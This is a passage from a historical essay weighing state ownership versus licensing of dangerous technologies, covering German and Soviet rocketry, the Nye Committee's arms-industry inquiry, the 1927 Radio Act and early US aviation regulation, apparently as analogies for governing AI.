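Germany got little for this. The factory built about 6,000 V-2s, and Neufeld told the National WWII Museum that the country would have done better to spend the money on conventional aircraft. The missile could not hit anything smaller than a city and carried only about a ton of explosive. Ballistic missiles became decisive weapons years later, when other governments had nuclear warheads to put on them.

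### Whether amateurs would have built a weapon anyway

The Soviet Union had amateurs too. In 1931 Fridrikh Tsander, an engineer who dreamed of flying to Mars, and Sergei Korolev, a young glider designer, helped start a rocket group in a Moscow wine cellar. Its members joked that the group's initials stood for "engineers working for nothing". A military laboratory in Leningrad was already developing rockets for the Red Army. Mikhail Tukhachevsky, who was in charge of the Army's weapons, decided to combine the laboratory with the Moscow group, and in 1932 the Army began to help fund the group. In August 1933 the group launched its first rocket, which rose 400 meters.

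Tukhachevsky signed the decree merging the amateurs with the military laboratory on September 21, 1933, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *History of the Rocket Research Institute, RNII*. The amateurs had supported the plan because it brought wages and proper workshops. The new institute's main contribution to the war was the truck-mounted Katyusha rocket, which used solid fuel and grew out of the military laboratory's work rather than the amateurs'. The institute produced nothing like the V-2, partly because Stalin's police shot Tukhachevsky and the institute's director and sent Korolev to a labor camp.

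The merger suggests that Germany was not unusual in seeing a weapon in the amateurs' rockets, since another army did the same within about a year. It also shows that taking over the amateurs did not guarantee a long-range missile. Germany built one because its Army protected the project and funded it for more than a decade.

Robert Goddard's work in the United States shows how far private money could take rocket development. Goddard, a physics professor, flew the world's first liquid-fuel rocket in 1926, five years before the VfR flew anything. Siddiqi (2004) notes that historians have traditionally portrayed him as a lone pioneer. From 1930 the Guggenheim family paid for most of his work, giving him a little under $200,000 over about a decade. He had far more money than the VfR, but his rockets never rose much above 9,000 feet.

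Goddard was willing to build weapons. He had demonstrated a small battlefield rocket to the US Army just before the Armistice in 1918, but the Army lost interest when the war ended. He had neither a government that wanted a long-range missile nor the hundreds of engineers needed to build one. He also worked in near secrecy with a few assistants, so a well-run private company could probably have achieved more than he did.

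Neither comparison is a controlled experiment, but both suggest that the VfR, which could not pay its water bill, was unlikely to produce a weapon like the V-2 by 1944. German companies might have continued the work, but the buyers they had found wanted rockets for modest uses. The aircraft maker Junkers, for example, signed a contract with one of the VfR's founders for rockets to help seaplanes take off. Only a government had a use for a missile that cost as much as an aircraft and could be fired just once. The German state therefore made rockets much more dangerous, and did so sooner than private developers would have.

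### One regime, or states in general

The V-2 shows how dangerous the Nazis were, but its history is also evidence about governments in general. The Army approved its rocket budget, tested the amateurs' rocket and hired von Braun while Germany was still a republic. Neufeld, in *The Rocket and the Reich*, traces the program to Becker and the Army rather than to the Nazi Party. Even later, Hitler could neither make the Army build as many V-2s as he wanted nor force it to give up the program, according to The New York Review of Books. The Germans hoped to break civilians' morale by bombarding them, and Siebeneichner finds similar thinking in Britain at the time.

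The objection is much stronger when applied to the camps. The Army's officers wanted a missile in 1932, but they had no plan to build it with slaves. A democratic government would probably have developed the same weapon without working thousands of prisoners to death. More prisoners died at Mittelbau than were killed by the missile. A democratic government would also have found it harder to imprison a man for selling rescue rockets.

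Democracies have also taken control of technologies to build weapons, as the growth of the American nuclear stockpile shows. The US Army showed little interest in Goddard's liquid-fuel rockets between the wars, but after the Second World War it brought von Braun and many of his colleagues to America to work on ballistic missiles.

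## The campaign against private arms makers between the wars

Critics of the arms industry in the 1920s and 1930s thought that companies with weapons to sell usually influenced the governments that bought them, whereas the demand for Germany's long-range missile came from the Army. The campaign against private arms makers is the only one of the historical cases in which people wanted a state takeover because they thought private profit was itself the danger.

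### The "merchants of death" argument

The idea had official support from 1919. In Article 8 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the member states agreed that private manufacture of munitions was "open to grave objections", and they asked the League's Council to advise on how to prevent its "evil effects". The Council was to take into account the needs of members that could not make their own weapons.

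The best-known version appeared in *Merchants of Death*, a 1934 bestseller by Helmuth Engelbrecht, an instructor at the University of Chicago, and the journalist Frank Hanighen. In outline, the critics argued as follows:

1. Arms companies earn more when countries fear or fight each other.
2. Their customers are governments, so a large sale can depend on a few officials, and it pays to bribe them.
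3. A sale to one country frightens its neighbors into buying too. Salesmen therefore have a reason to spread alarm and to supply both sides.
4. Disarmament and peace settlements cost the companies orders, so the companies obstruct them.
5. As a result, governments buy more weapons than they need, and wars become more likely.

A critic who wants state ownership must also believe that regulation can't restrain the companies. Engelbrecht and Hanighen were more careful than their title suggests. The American Conservative's later article on the controversy, *Merchants of Death*, calls their book even-tempered and points out that it did not treat arms makers as the sole cause of war.

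### What the Nye Committee found

Senator Gerald Nye of North Dakota was less cautious, promising that his committee's investigation would show war to be "a matter of profit for the few". Over the next 18 months the seven senators held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. and Pierre du Pont, according to *Merchants of Death*, a short account by the U.S. Senate Historical Office. Nye's announcing his conclusion in advance is grounds for some suspicion, but much of the committee's evidence came from the companies' own letters.

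The evidence of bribery was strong. In the U.S. Senate's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936), all seven committee members agreed that almost every American arms company they investigated had at times used favors and commissions that amounted to bribing foreign officials or their friends. They said European companies did the same, and that some American executives apparently didn't know what their agents were doing.

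The committee also showed how companies profited from selling to rivals. A Boeing agent in China sold ten planes to the government in Canton and reported that the sale was "quite a stimulant" to business with the competing government in Nanking. During the conflict between Colombia and Peru over the town of Leticia, arms companies told each country what the other planned to buy. A salesman for Federal Laboratories complained that "a fellow has to wish for trouble to make a living" in his business.

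Arms companies resented peace efforts. After Peru and Chile resumed diplomatic relations, a vice president of Electric Boat, which sold submarines to Peru, wrote to the British company that supplied Chile about the "pernicious activities of our State Department". In 1927 three American shipbuilders secretly paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to attend a naval disarmament conference in Geneva. They had $53.7 million of cruiser orders at stake and probably wanted the conference to fail. Shearer later took credit for its failure, but the episode is poor evidence that the shipbuilders caused it, because lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their results and the American and British governments already disagreed about cruisers.

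At home, the main complaint was about prices. In 1933 two shipbuilders wrote down the names of the low bidders for Navy contracts weeks before the Navy opened the bids. The big yards had made profits of 22% to 37% on the six cruisers for which the committee had figures. The U.S. Senate's *Report on Government Manufacture of Munitions* (1936) reprints the committee's remark about the yards: "If there were no conversations about bidding among them, there was telepathy." In 1932 the chemical company DuPont was charging the U.S. government 71 cents a pound for rifle powder. It authorized its Paris agent to offer the powder to a British buyer for the equivalent of 54.5 cents and told him to keep that price secret.

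The committee showed that arms companies made some local arms races worse, chiefly in South America and China. It never showed that arms makers had brought the United States into the First World War. Its members also wrote that the evidence did not show that arms makers alone had started any war, a small concession, since hardly any war has a single cause.

The inquiry ended abruptly in early 1936. Nye had suggested that President Wilson withheld essential information from Congress as it considered declaring war in 1917. Democratic senators were furious, and the Senate cut off the committee's funding.

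### The split over government ownership

All seven members wanted at least strict regulation. Nye and three Democrats also recommended that the government own enough plants to build all the Navy's warships and to make its armor, shells and gun forgings, and the Army's powder and small arms.

The committee majority's best argument for government ownership was that companies easily evaded regulation. The Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 limited profits on Navy ships to 11.1% of cost, so a company could keep more money by reporting higher costs. Soon after the law passed, shipbuilders and their suppliers met to agree on how to count overhead. The Navy had no staff to check the figures, and the Treasury would not see them until three or four years after work on a ship began. The committee thought that real enforcement would require permanent auditors in the yards. The majority also argued that any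 effective control over the companies' foreign dealings would amount to control of their management, so the government might as well own the plants.

The proposal was less radical than it sounds. The government already built about half of the Navy's warships and made the Army's rifles. The new plants would meet only peacetime needs, and in a war the government would install its own tools in private factories.

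The majority left out aircraft, although aircraft companies depended almost entirely on government orders and subsidies. It explained that airplanes and engines, unlike shells or armor, were "still rapidly developing arts". Government arsenals had struggled with aircraft engines because newer models could appear before officials had finished writing a specification. The same reasoning would leave AI in private hands, since AI is changing at least as fast as aircraft were then.

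The other three members, Walter George, Arthur Vandenberg and Warren Barbour, replied that government plants would create their own pressure for weapons. Local politicians would want the plants to run at full capacity whatever the country needed, and so would officials, because idle capacity raises the cost of each shell. The minority also worried that private companies with no practice in making arms would be less useful in a war.

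The majority answered that the existing arsenals had not overloaded the Army and Navy with weapons. That was true, but the country had been at peace since 1918 and the arsenals made only part of what the services used. Congress never adopted the plan.

### Whether government plants were cheaper

The committee had some useful evidence on cost, because government plants were already competing with private ones. In 1928 four ammunition companies compared their costs with those of the Army's Frankford Arsenal in Philadelphia. They used their own accounting methods and charged the arsenal for taxes and interest that it didn't pay. Frankford still made a thousand rifle cartridges for $31.87, while the companies' costs ranged from $36.86 to $41.30 before any profit.

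Between 1926 and 1935, Frankford also underbid all the steel companies on 35 of 71 shell items, or on 48 once the committee allowed for the government's cost of inspecting private work. When Frankford did not bid, a private company called Tredegar often bid far less than the larger steelmakers, so the lower prices may have had as much to do with real competition as with public ownership.

The government's armor plant looks like a more direct test. Three companies made all of the Navy's armor. Josephus Daniels, who later tried to win the Navy a monopoly of wireless, complained that their bids were often "identical to a cent", according to *To Break the Armour Ring*, a newspaper report of the time. American Heritage's *The Armor-plate Scandal* (2025) blames the Navy for the identical bids. The Navy wanted to keep all three companies in business, so it divided large contracts equally among those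 that would match the lowest price, and none gained by bidding low.

A Navy report estimated that a government plant could make armor for $314 a ton, when the companies were receiving $454. In 1916 Bethlehem Steel fought the proposed plant with advertisements in 3,257 newspapers. The company gave the current price as $425 and offered to supply armor for $395, or for whatever price the Federal Trade Commission thought fair. So the threat of a public competitor led the company to offer a 7% cut before the plant was built. Congress authorized the plant that August anyway.

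Construction of the armor works in South Charleston, West Virginia, didn't begin until October 1918. Workers first poured steel there in February 1921, and the Navy halted construction a year later, when the plant was nearly complete (Salisbury 2006, *Rendered Obsolete*). American Heritage, which treats the project as a lesson in government incompetence, says the plant went millions of dollars over budget and could not make armor for much less than double the private price.

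American Heritage gives no source for that figure, and even if it is right, it would not settle the question. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 stopped most battleship construction, so the plant had almost nothing to make. Bethlehem's president had testified in 1917 that armor would cost about $500 a ton from a plant running at a third of its capacity, and $315 from one running at full capacity. The $315 figure almost exactly matches the Navy's estimate. The Navy was probably right about what armor would cost from a busy plant, but its own plant never had enough work.

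Camp (2002), in *Birch rod to arsenal*, agrees that the plant failed in its original purpose, but credits it with pioneering the "yardstick", a public plant whose costs show whether private prices are reasonable. Franklin Roosevelt, who had worked under Daniels, applied the idea to electricity with the Tennessee Valley Authority. The plant did reopen, although American Heritage says it never did. From 1939 a private steel company ran it for the Navy, which paid the company's costs plus a fixed fee, and a wartime contract tripled the plant's size.

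### What the United States, Britain and France did

In 1935 Congress chose licensing, passing a neutrality law that required arms makers to register with the government and get a license for each export. The law also banned sales to countries at war. Some companies failed to register at first. Officials could now see who was selling weapons abroad and stop particular sales, which addressed some of the committee's worst findings, but the law did nothing about overcharging at home. After war began in Europe in 1939, Congress lifted the ban so that Britain and France could buy American arms.

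Britain considered a full state monopoly on arms manufacture. In February 1935 the government appointed a Royal Commission under Sir John Bankes. Its terms of reference, held in The National Archives, were to examine whether Britain should prohibit private arms manufacture, alone or together with other countries. The commission held 22 public sessions. Arming All Sides' *The Arms Trade on Trial* (2014), written by a campaign group, describes the inquiry as probably the closest Britain has come to banning private arms sales.

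The commissioners unanimously rejected a state monopoly and asked for stricter state control. United Press Association's *British Findings*, a dispatch from shortly before publication, gave three of their reasons. A monopoly would need a special reserve of labor, presumably because, unlike a private engineering company, it could not move workers over from civilian production. It might also bring arms into party politics. The commissioners also did not believe that private manufacture had led to great abuse. However, they scolded the government for its lax control over arms exports, as Anderson's *The Ghost of Sir Richard Scott's Inquiry* describes.

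In May 1937 the government accepted the commission's conclusion against a monopoly but refused to create the ministry of supply that the commission wanted for all three armed services. The Spectator's *The Trade in Arms* (1937) observed that ministers enthusiastically endorsed every negative conclusion and found good reasons to reject the positive ones. The government created a supply ministry two years later, on the eve of war.

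France went furthest. In August 1936 its new left-wing Popular Front government gained the power to nationalize arms factories, but The Spectator (1936) noted in October that the government had so far made little use of it. Over the following months the government took majority stakes in most of the companies that built airframes and merged them into six regional firms. It kept several former owners as managers, and most engine makers stayed private.

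French aircraft output fell in 1937, and for most of 1938 the factories delivered about 40 or 50 military planes a month. By the spring of 1940 they were delivering several hundred a month. Critics have blamed nationalization for the slow start ever since the Vichy regime put Popular Front leaders on trial in 1942 for France's defeat. Some historians reply that the private companies had been small and badly equipped, and that the reorganization made the expansion possible. Others credit the expansion mainly to the large orders and investment in machine tools that began in 1938.

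The timing best fits the last explanation, because output rose when the money arrived, more than a year after the change of ownership. The reorganization probably reduced output somewhat in 1937. But the government also shortened the working week and kept changing which aircraft it wanted, so nobody can say how much of the delay came from nationalization.

### Profit and the demand for weapons

The French case also fits poorly with the theory that private profit drives armament. The government removed much of the profit from building aircraft, then ordered as many as it could get because Germany was rearming. The Soviet Union had no private arms makers and built up an enormous arsenal in the same years.

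The Nye Committee's findings also indicate that military officials wanted a large arms industry for their own reasons, not only because companies pressed them. The committee's members complained that the War Department encouraged American companies to sell modern weapons abroad so that they would still be in business when the next war came. General Ruggles of the Ordnance Department thought keeping DuPont in the powder business mattered far more than protecting its manufacturing secrets. Shearer testified that an admiral had urged him to go to Geneva and that he had received secret Navy information. These officials would still have wanted a large arms industry if the government had owned it.

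State ownership would still have saved money on standard goods such as cartridges and ended the companies' secret payments to lobbyists. It might also have reduced bribery abroad, although the managers of a state factory with spare capacity can want foreign customers too.

Agreements between governments did more to limit the weapons themselves. The Washington treaty left both the private armor makers and the Navy's new plant with little work. The British commissioners also thought that international limits on armaments would do most to reduce the objections to arms exports, as The Spectator's *The State and the Arms Industry* (1936) reported. At the League's disarmament conference, the committee on arms manufacture dealt with state factories as well as private ones, as the title of its report indicates (Komarnicki, *Progress Report to the General Commission*, 1933). The conference failed,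 and Germany rearmed openly.

The campaign still has supporters. Jacobin's *Congress Must Investigate War Profiteers Once Again* (2026) calls for a new Nye Committee after President Trump requested a $445 billion increase in the defense budget. Such an inquiry might well find overcharging, but the president and Congress decide how much to spend on weapons, and they would do so even if the government owned every arms factory.

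## The Radio Act of 1927 and the licensing of broadcasters

The majority of the Nye Committee doubted that regulation could restrain private arms makers. American radio is a useful test of whether regulation can work in another industry. Congress refused to give the Navy a radio monopoly in 1919 and chose licensing in 1927. Licensing left stations in private hands and removed much of the interference between them, but it also gave officials influence over what people could say on the air.

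### Why two stations can't share a frequency

A radio station transmits a steady wave, called the carrier, and varies it to carry sound. The carrier's frequency is its number of cycles per second, which engineers in the 1920s counted in thousands, or kilocycles. The spectrum is the range of frequencies that radio can use.

Suppose two towns 100 miles apart each have a station on 1,000 kilocycles. A listener halfway between them hears both programs at once. If one transmitter drifts to 1,001 kilocycles, the two carriers also combine in the listener's radio to make a whistle at 1,000 cycles per second, the difference between their frequencies. The whistle can ruin one station's program even where the other station is too faint to understand. Moving one station to 1,010 kilocycles raises the whistle to 10,000 cycles per second, which radios of the time hardly reproduced. The stations could also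 take turns, reduce their power or move farther apart.

The Federal Radio Commission (1927), which Congress created that year, explained in its first annual report that channels had to be 10 kilocycles apart to prevent audible whistles, and that stations in the same large city had to be 50 kilocycles apart. After setting aside six channels for Canada, the commission had 89 for American broadcasters. With stations 50 kilocycles apart, a city had room for about 20 at a time, but New York and Chicago had more than 100 between them.

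### How the 1912 law broke down

Congress wrote the Radio Act of 1912 for wireless telegraphy, before regular broadcasting began in November 1920. By the end of 1922 there were 576 broadcasting stations (Hazlett 1990, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*). Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, tried to ration frequencies, although the Attorney General had earlier advised that the Secretary could not refuse qualified applicants.

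Intercity Radio Co., which sent telegrams by radio from New York, was the first company to defeat Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover in court. Hoover had refused to renew its license because he could find no wavelength on which it wouldn't interfere with other stations. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co.* (1923), a federal appeals court ruled that he had to issue the license. His only discretion was in choosing the wavelength that would cause the least interference.

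Hoover kept assigning wavelengths and hours, and most broadcasters cooperated. In 1925 his department stopped issuing new broadcasting licenses, so newcomers had to buy an existing station.

The Zenith Radio Corporation's license let its station near Chicago broadcast for two hours a week, on Thursday nights, and only when General Electric's Denver station didn't want the time. In December 1925 Zenith began broadcasting at other times on a wavelength reserved for Canada, and the government prosecuted. The judge in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926) ruled for the company. He held that Congress had not let the Secretary of Commerce add rules of his own, and asked what standard Congress had given the Secretary for dividing time between Zenith and General Electric.

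Hoover didn't appeal the Zenith ruling. He asked for an opinion from the acting Attorney General, who agreed with the ruling on July 8, 1926. For the next seven months, stations could choose their own frequencies, power and hours.

Some stations increased their power five or ten times, and 41 used or overlapped the Canadian channels. Another 129 operated between the regular channels, and each interfered with the channels on both sides. One of the new commissioners, Orestes Caldwell, said a listener might mistake the radio for "a peanut roaster with assorted whistles". He counted 250 new stations in this period. The country had roughly 500 stations before the controls lapsed and 732 when the commission started work in March 1927.

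### What Congress enacted

Congress's stopgap resolution of December 1926 (reproduced in the U.S. Code) limited new broadcasting licenses to 90 days and required applicants to waive any claim to a wavelength. The Radio Act followed in February 1927 and kept the waiver, but let broadcasting licenses run for up to three years.

The Act required the licensing authority to grant a license if doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a phrase Congress didn't define. The authority had to refuse anyone whom a federal court had found guilty of monopolizing radio. Applicants could appeal a refusal to a federal court. A station that gave time to one political candidate had to offer equal opportunities to the others.

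The Federal Radio Commission had five members, one from each of five regional zones and no more than three from the same party. None could have a financial interest in the radio business. Congress expected the commission to do most of the licensing for only a year, after which the Secretary of Commerce would handle routine applications and the commission would decide disputed ones. Instead, Congress kept renewing the commission's powers, and in 1934 it gave them to a permanent successor, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). This fits Higgs's ratchet effect, though some agency would have had to manage interference anyway.

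Section 29 of the Act gave the licensing authority no power of censorship. But applicants outnumbered channels, so officials had to choose among them, and they could hardly do so without considering what each one broadcast. Commissioner Henry Bellows admitted this in April 1927, telling the League of Women Voters that the physical limits of radio forced "a censorship of the most extraordinary kind".

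### Clearing the air

The commission began badly prepared. *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927* notes that Congress had given it no resources, that the Senate had not confirmed all the commissioners, and that the commission lost two of them in its first year. Its first chairman was William Bullard, the admiral who had helped found RCA.

The Federal Radio Commission still made quick progress. It cleared the Canadian channels and moved the 129 stations that had been operating between channels. In June 1927 it gave nearly every station a new assignment, with a license lasting only 60 days so that it could correct mistakes. Dissatisfied broadcasters could ask for a hearing. Zenith's station, which wanted a different frequency, got the first hearing and lost.

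The commission reported that reception had improved, though it had an obvious reason to think so. It also acknowledged that interference remained, and wrote that no plan could end it without eliminating at least 400 stations, which the law gave it no power to buy out.

### The reallocation of 1928

In March 1928 Congress passed the Davis Amendment, named after Representative Ewin Davis of Tennessee. Southern politicians had complained that the Northeast and Chicago had too many stations. The amendment required the commission to divide licenses, frequencies, power and hours equally among the five zones, so the thinly populated West would receive as large a share as the Northeast.

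That spring the commission also told 164 stations to show why they deserved to keep their licenses. Most survived, many with less power or shorter hours, but dozens closed. In November it again moved most of the country's stations to new frequencies. It reserved 40 "clear channels", each for a single powerful station to broadcast at night without interference. The remaining stations, about 600, had to share the other 50 channels.

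Rural listeners gained, because a clear-channel station could reach people hundreds of miles away who had no local station. The new national networks, NBC and CBS, also gained. Of 24 stations that received clear channels from the commission, 21 carried network programs.

Small and noncommercial stations lost the most. The historian Robert McChesney found that colleges ran 95 stations in 1927 and fewer than half as many by 1930. Some would have closed anyway for lack of money, since college stations had been disappearing before the Act. But the commission often made them share a frequency with a commercial station or broadcast only during the day, when few people could listen.

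A station could also lose its frequency because of its location. In 1931 the commission ordered two Chicago stations off their shared frequency and gave it to a station in Gary, Indiana, because Illinois had more than its quota and Indiana had less. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1933. It reasoned that Congress had authorized licensing because frequencies were limited, and that Congress wanted to secure "a reasonable equality of opportunity". Unlike the railroad companies in 1917, the Chicago owners received no compensation.

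By the early 1930s the country had about 600 stations, still far more than the commission had once thought could operate with good reception. The commission had reduced interference mostly by separating stations geographically, lowering their power and having them share hours.

### Brinkley and Shuler

John Brinkley ran a hospital in Milford, Kansas, where he implanted goat glands in men who wanted to recover their virility. On his radio station, KFKB, he read out letters from listeners he had never examined and recommended medicines by number. Druggists who sold the medicines paid him a share.

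In 1930 the commission voted three to two against renewing the station's license. Brinkley argued that this was censorship. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1931, because the commission had not inspected any program before broadcast and could consider a station's past conduct when deciding whether to renew.

Robert Shuler, a Methodist pastor in Los Angeles, used his church's station to attack Catholics, Jews, judges and city officials. Some of the corruption he denounced was real. He once announced that he had damaging information about a prominent man and would reveal it unless he received $100, and several people sent money. The commission refused to renew the station's license in 1931, although its examiner had recommended renewal. The appeals court upheld the refusal the next year.

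The commission had a strong case against Brinkley, whose advice could have killed people, but a much weaker one against Shuler. A few months before it acted against Shuler, the Supreme Court had ruled in *Near v. Minnesota* that the state could not shut down a newspaper that published similar attacks on officials and Jews. Anyone Shuler slandered could have sued him, and prosecutors could have charged him if he had committed extortion. Instead, the commission closed his station, even though Congress had denied it the power to censor.

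Such refusals were rare, but every broadcaster knew its license would expire within three years. By the time Shuler lost his license, the usual term was six months. Nobody can measure how much controversial speech stations avoided as a result.

### Whether property rights would have worked

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the licensing system rested on a mistake. Moss and Fein (2003) summarize his reasoning in *Radio Regulation Revisited*. Almost every resource is scarce, and the government doesn't usually decide who gets it. A field can't be used for parking and for growing wheat at the same time, so the law gives someone the exclusive right to use it, and others can offer to buy that right. Coase thought Congress could have treated frequencies the same way and sold them to the highest bidders.

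Thomas Hazlett agrees with Coase about the economics but thinks that Congress knew what it was doing. He argues as follows:

1. To prevent interference, someone must define exclusive rights to frequencies and enforce them. The government doesn't also have to choose who holds the rights.
2. Before 1926, Hoover's department largely respected existing stations' claims and let buyers of stations keep the licenses. This worked fairly well.
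3. Hoover could have appealed the Zenith decision. He let confusion spread instead, which put pressure on Congress to pass the law he wanted.
4. In November 1926 a court started to solve the problem without new legislation.
5. Congress then ruled out private rights in frequencies. Established broadcasters got free frequencies and protection from newcomers, and politicians got influence over broadcasters.

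The court case in the fourth step was *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*. According to Quimbee's *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc*, the Chicago Tribune's station had built an audience on one wavelength before a competitor moved to a nearby one in September 1926 and disrupted its programs. A judge in Chicago ordered the competitor to stay at least 50 kilocycles away because the Tribune had used its wavelength first. The magazine Radio Broadcast reported around that time that various courts were upholding such priority rights.

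Moss and Fein defend the lawmakers. They accept that Congress knew about property rights, but argue that it rejected them because it feared a few owners would dominate political debate. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas pointed out in 1926 that if a trust bought every newspaper, competitors could start new ones, but nobody could start a new station once the channels were full. Moss and Fein compare frequencies to votes. A market in votes would be efficient in a narrow sense, but would give too much power to the richest people.

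They also point to the rule against foreign-controlled stations, which reduced the number of possible buyers and so probably lowered the stations' value. If Congress had written the law mainly to enrich existing broadcasters, it would have had little reason to include that rule.

### Weighing the dispute

Coase was wrong about what lawmakers understood. In January 1926 Senator Robert Howell told a Senate hearing that he wanted to force any claims of ownership into the open "now, and not 25 years from now".

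The same hearing is a problem for the strongest version of Hazlett's account, because it took place ten months before *Oak Leaves*. The economist Charlotte Twight argued that the case therefore could not have been pivotal. Hazlett (1998), in *Oak Leaves and the Origins of the 1927 Radio Act*, replied that the ruling helped to motivate Congress and that Twight's evidence supported his view. This more modest claim is reasonable, since senators already opposed private rights in frequencies and the ruling gave them a reason to hurry.

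The ruling was only a preliminary order from a state trial court. A Chicago judge could protect the Tribune from a neighbor, but couldn't easily stop a distant station in another state or clear the channels reserved for Canada. With 732 stations on the air, settling every conflict by lawsuit would have taken years. Congress could have avoided this by defining property rights to frequencies in federal law, so Coase and Hazlett are right that interference alone didn't require officials to judge programs. Since 1994 the FCC has auctioned many licenses for mobile phones and other services. Buyers must still follow technical rules, but officials don't decide which bidder most deserves a frequency.

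Hazlett has the better evidence on who benefited. At the commission's first hearings, industry representatives opposed adding channels to the broadcasting band, which would have made room for more stations. They had a fair point, since many existing radios couldn't tune to the new channels, but keeping the band narrow also protected their stations from competition. According to a version of the argument published by Clemson University (2017), the large stations saw the public interest test as "money in the bank".

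In a 2014 sequel to his original article, Hazlett treats the Communications Act of 1934 as further evidence of what Congress had wanted. By then lawmakers had seen seven years of results from the 1927 law, and they reenacted all of it. The Senate also voted down a proposal to reserve a quarter of all channels for nonprofit stations. This suggests that most lawmakers were willing to tolerate the networks' dominance, but it does not show that they intended it in 1927.

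Moss and Fein concede that the commission favored commercial broadcasters, and suggest that officials may have thought bland networks were unlikely to abuse their power over the airwaves. That may explain the officials' motives, but it is a weak defense of the results. Congress had wanted to prevent a few owners from controlling radio, yet by the 1930s two companies supplied much of what Americans heard in the evening. An unregulated market might have become just as concentrated, since networks could spread the cost of a program over many stations.

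Britain moved closer to state ownership in January 1927, when it gave broadcasting to a public corporation, the BBC. The BBC could plan all its transmitters together and had no domestic competitors to interfere with. But for several years it also kept Winston Churchill from broadcasting his objections to the government's India policy. American licensing left more interference but allowed more independent voices. Licensing was enough to solve the interference problem, and property rights under federal law would probably have been enough too. The public interest test, which neither solution required, caused the damage to free speech.

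### A hazard that listeners could hear

Radio interference was unusually easy to control through licensing. Listeners noticed it at once, and regulators could identify an offending station from its broadcasts. Broadcasters also wanted rules, because interference drove away their audiences. And because interference did little lasting harm, the commission could learn by trial and error.

Radio differed from a technology whose first serious accident could kill thousands of people, or whose owners could profit while others bore the risk. It is good evidence that licenses can coordinate hundreds of private operators, but it offers little evidence about whether they can prevent a rare disaster. Aviation is a better test of that because its accidents were deadly.

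Brinkley's medical advice was the closest broadcasting came to a physical danger, and his case also showed the limits of American licensing. In 1931 he opened a station in Mexico, just across the border from Del Rio, Texas, with about ten times the power of the one he had lost, and listeners in Kansas could hear him again. Congress tried in 1934 to stop broadcasters from sending programs from American studios to foreign transmitters without permission, but he stayed on the air for most of the decade. Mexico closed his station for good in 1941, after the two governments agreed on frequencies.

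## Federal control of US commercial aviation, 1926 to 1938

Early plane crashes were often deadly, unlike radio interference, and officials counted them. The government began licensing pilots and aircraft in 1927, and by 1938 American airlines were flying about 15 times as far between fatal accidents as in 1928. The airlines stayed private throughout, but the government also ran the lights and radio stations that their pilots navigated by.

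### Why aviation companies asked for regulation

In *Bonfires to Beacons*, a history of federal aviation policy in these years, Nick Komons credits the Air Commerce Act of 1926 largely to President Coolidge's political skill. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)* quotes the passage. Coolidge had willing allies in the industry, which could not grow without help. Downs's *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* describes a public that distrusted flying, companies that could not get liability insurance, and a shortage of airports and marked routes.

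A crash by one careless operator could frighten passengers away from every other company, and a careful company had no easy way to prove it was careful. Engineers and industry representatives had already written a safety code, according to the survey *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*, but it was voluntary. A federal certificate would mean more to customers, insurers and investors.

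The companies also wanted public money. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, they were too small and financially weak to maintain the airways, which were chains of beacons and emergency landing fields that the Post Office had built for its mail planes. Under the 1926 law they had to accept inspection, but the government would pay for the airways.

### The laws of 1925 and 1926

The first of the three main laws, the Air Mail Act of 1925, moved flying out of the government's hands by letting the Post Office hire private carriers. Post Office pilots had carried the air mail since 1918. *The Air Mail Fiasco* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) reports that of the first 40, three died in 1919 and nine in 1920. By 1922 the pilots could fly for a whole year without a fatal accident. Contractors flew every route by September 1927.

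The government soon paid the contractors more per pound of mail than the postage cost. One carrier profited by mailing itself large numbers of Christmas cards, and another sent a cast-iron stove by air mail.

The *Air Commerce Act of 1926* required the Secretary of Commerce to register aircraft, rate their airworthiness, examine pilots and mechanics, and write traffic rules. Flying without the right certificate could bring a $500 penalty. Anyone who lost a certificate or was denied one could demand a public hearing. The Secretary could equip and operate airways, but not airports, and could not give any company exclusive use of an airway.

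Congress left the airlines free to choose their routes and fares, although in practice they depended on mail contracts. It also let the Secretary of Commerce rely on safety reports from qualified employees of the manufacturers. This reduced the need for government inspectors but meant trusting manufacturers to report faults in their own aircraft.

The first regulations took effect on December 31, 1926, after many conferences with pilots, operators and manufacturers. People who applied on time could keep flying until July 1927 while officials considered their applications. The FAA records that William MacCracken, the first head of the Commerce Department's new Aeronautics Branch, received pilot license number one after Orville Wright declined it. MacCracken had helped draft the Act and had been general counsel of an air mail company.

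The federal government had licensed civilian fliers once before, from February 1918 to July 1919, as a wartime security measure. The licensing that began in 1927 had no end date.

The Branch's worst early decision was to keep its findings on accidents secret, even though the Act required the Secretary to "investigate, record, and make public the causes of accidents". Johnson (2000), in *The "Rock"*, finds that the press and politicians began to object in late 1928, and that the Branch changed its policy after a 1931 crash killed Knute Rockne, the famous Notre Dame football coach.

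The change must have been incomplete, because TIME's *Transport* (1935) reported that the Commerce Department had kept its findings secret for years to protect airlines from bad publicity. It reported that publication became mandatory only in 1934. In June of that year, Congress amended the Act to provide for accident hearings, statements of probable cause and minimum safety standards for airlines (U.S. Congress, 1934).

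### The Army flies the mail

In February 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt ended the private mail contracts and gave the work to the Army Air Corps. He was responding to a scandal over the contracts, not to safety concerns. In 1930 Congress had given the Postmaster General, Walter Folger Brown, wide power to favor large carriers. Brown wanted a stable airline industry, and 24 of the 27 contracts went to airlines under three holding companies. One winner bid three times as much as a smaller rival. A Senate committee accused Brown and the airlines of fraud and collusion. MacCracken, by then a lawyer for the airlines, spent ten days in jail for contempt of the Senate after letting clients remove papers from his files.

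Roosevelt ordered the cancellation on February 9, effective at midnight on February 19. General Benjamin Foulois, the head of the Air Corps, had casually told a Post Office official that he could be ready in a week or ten days. Three of his pilots died in two training crashes before the service started.

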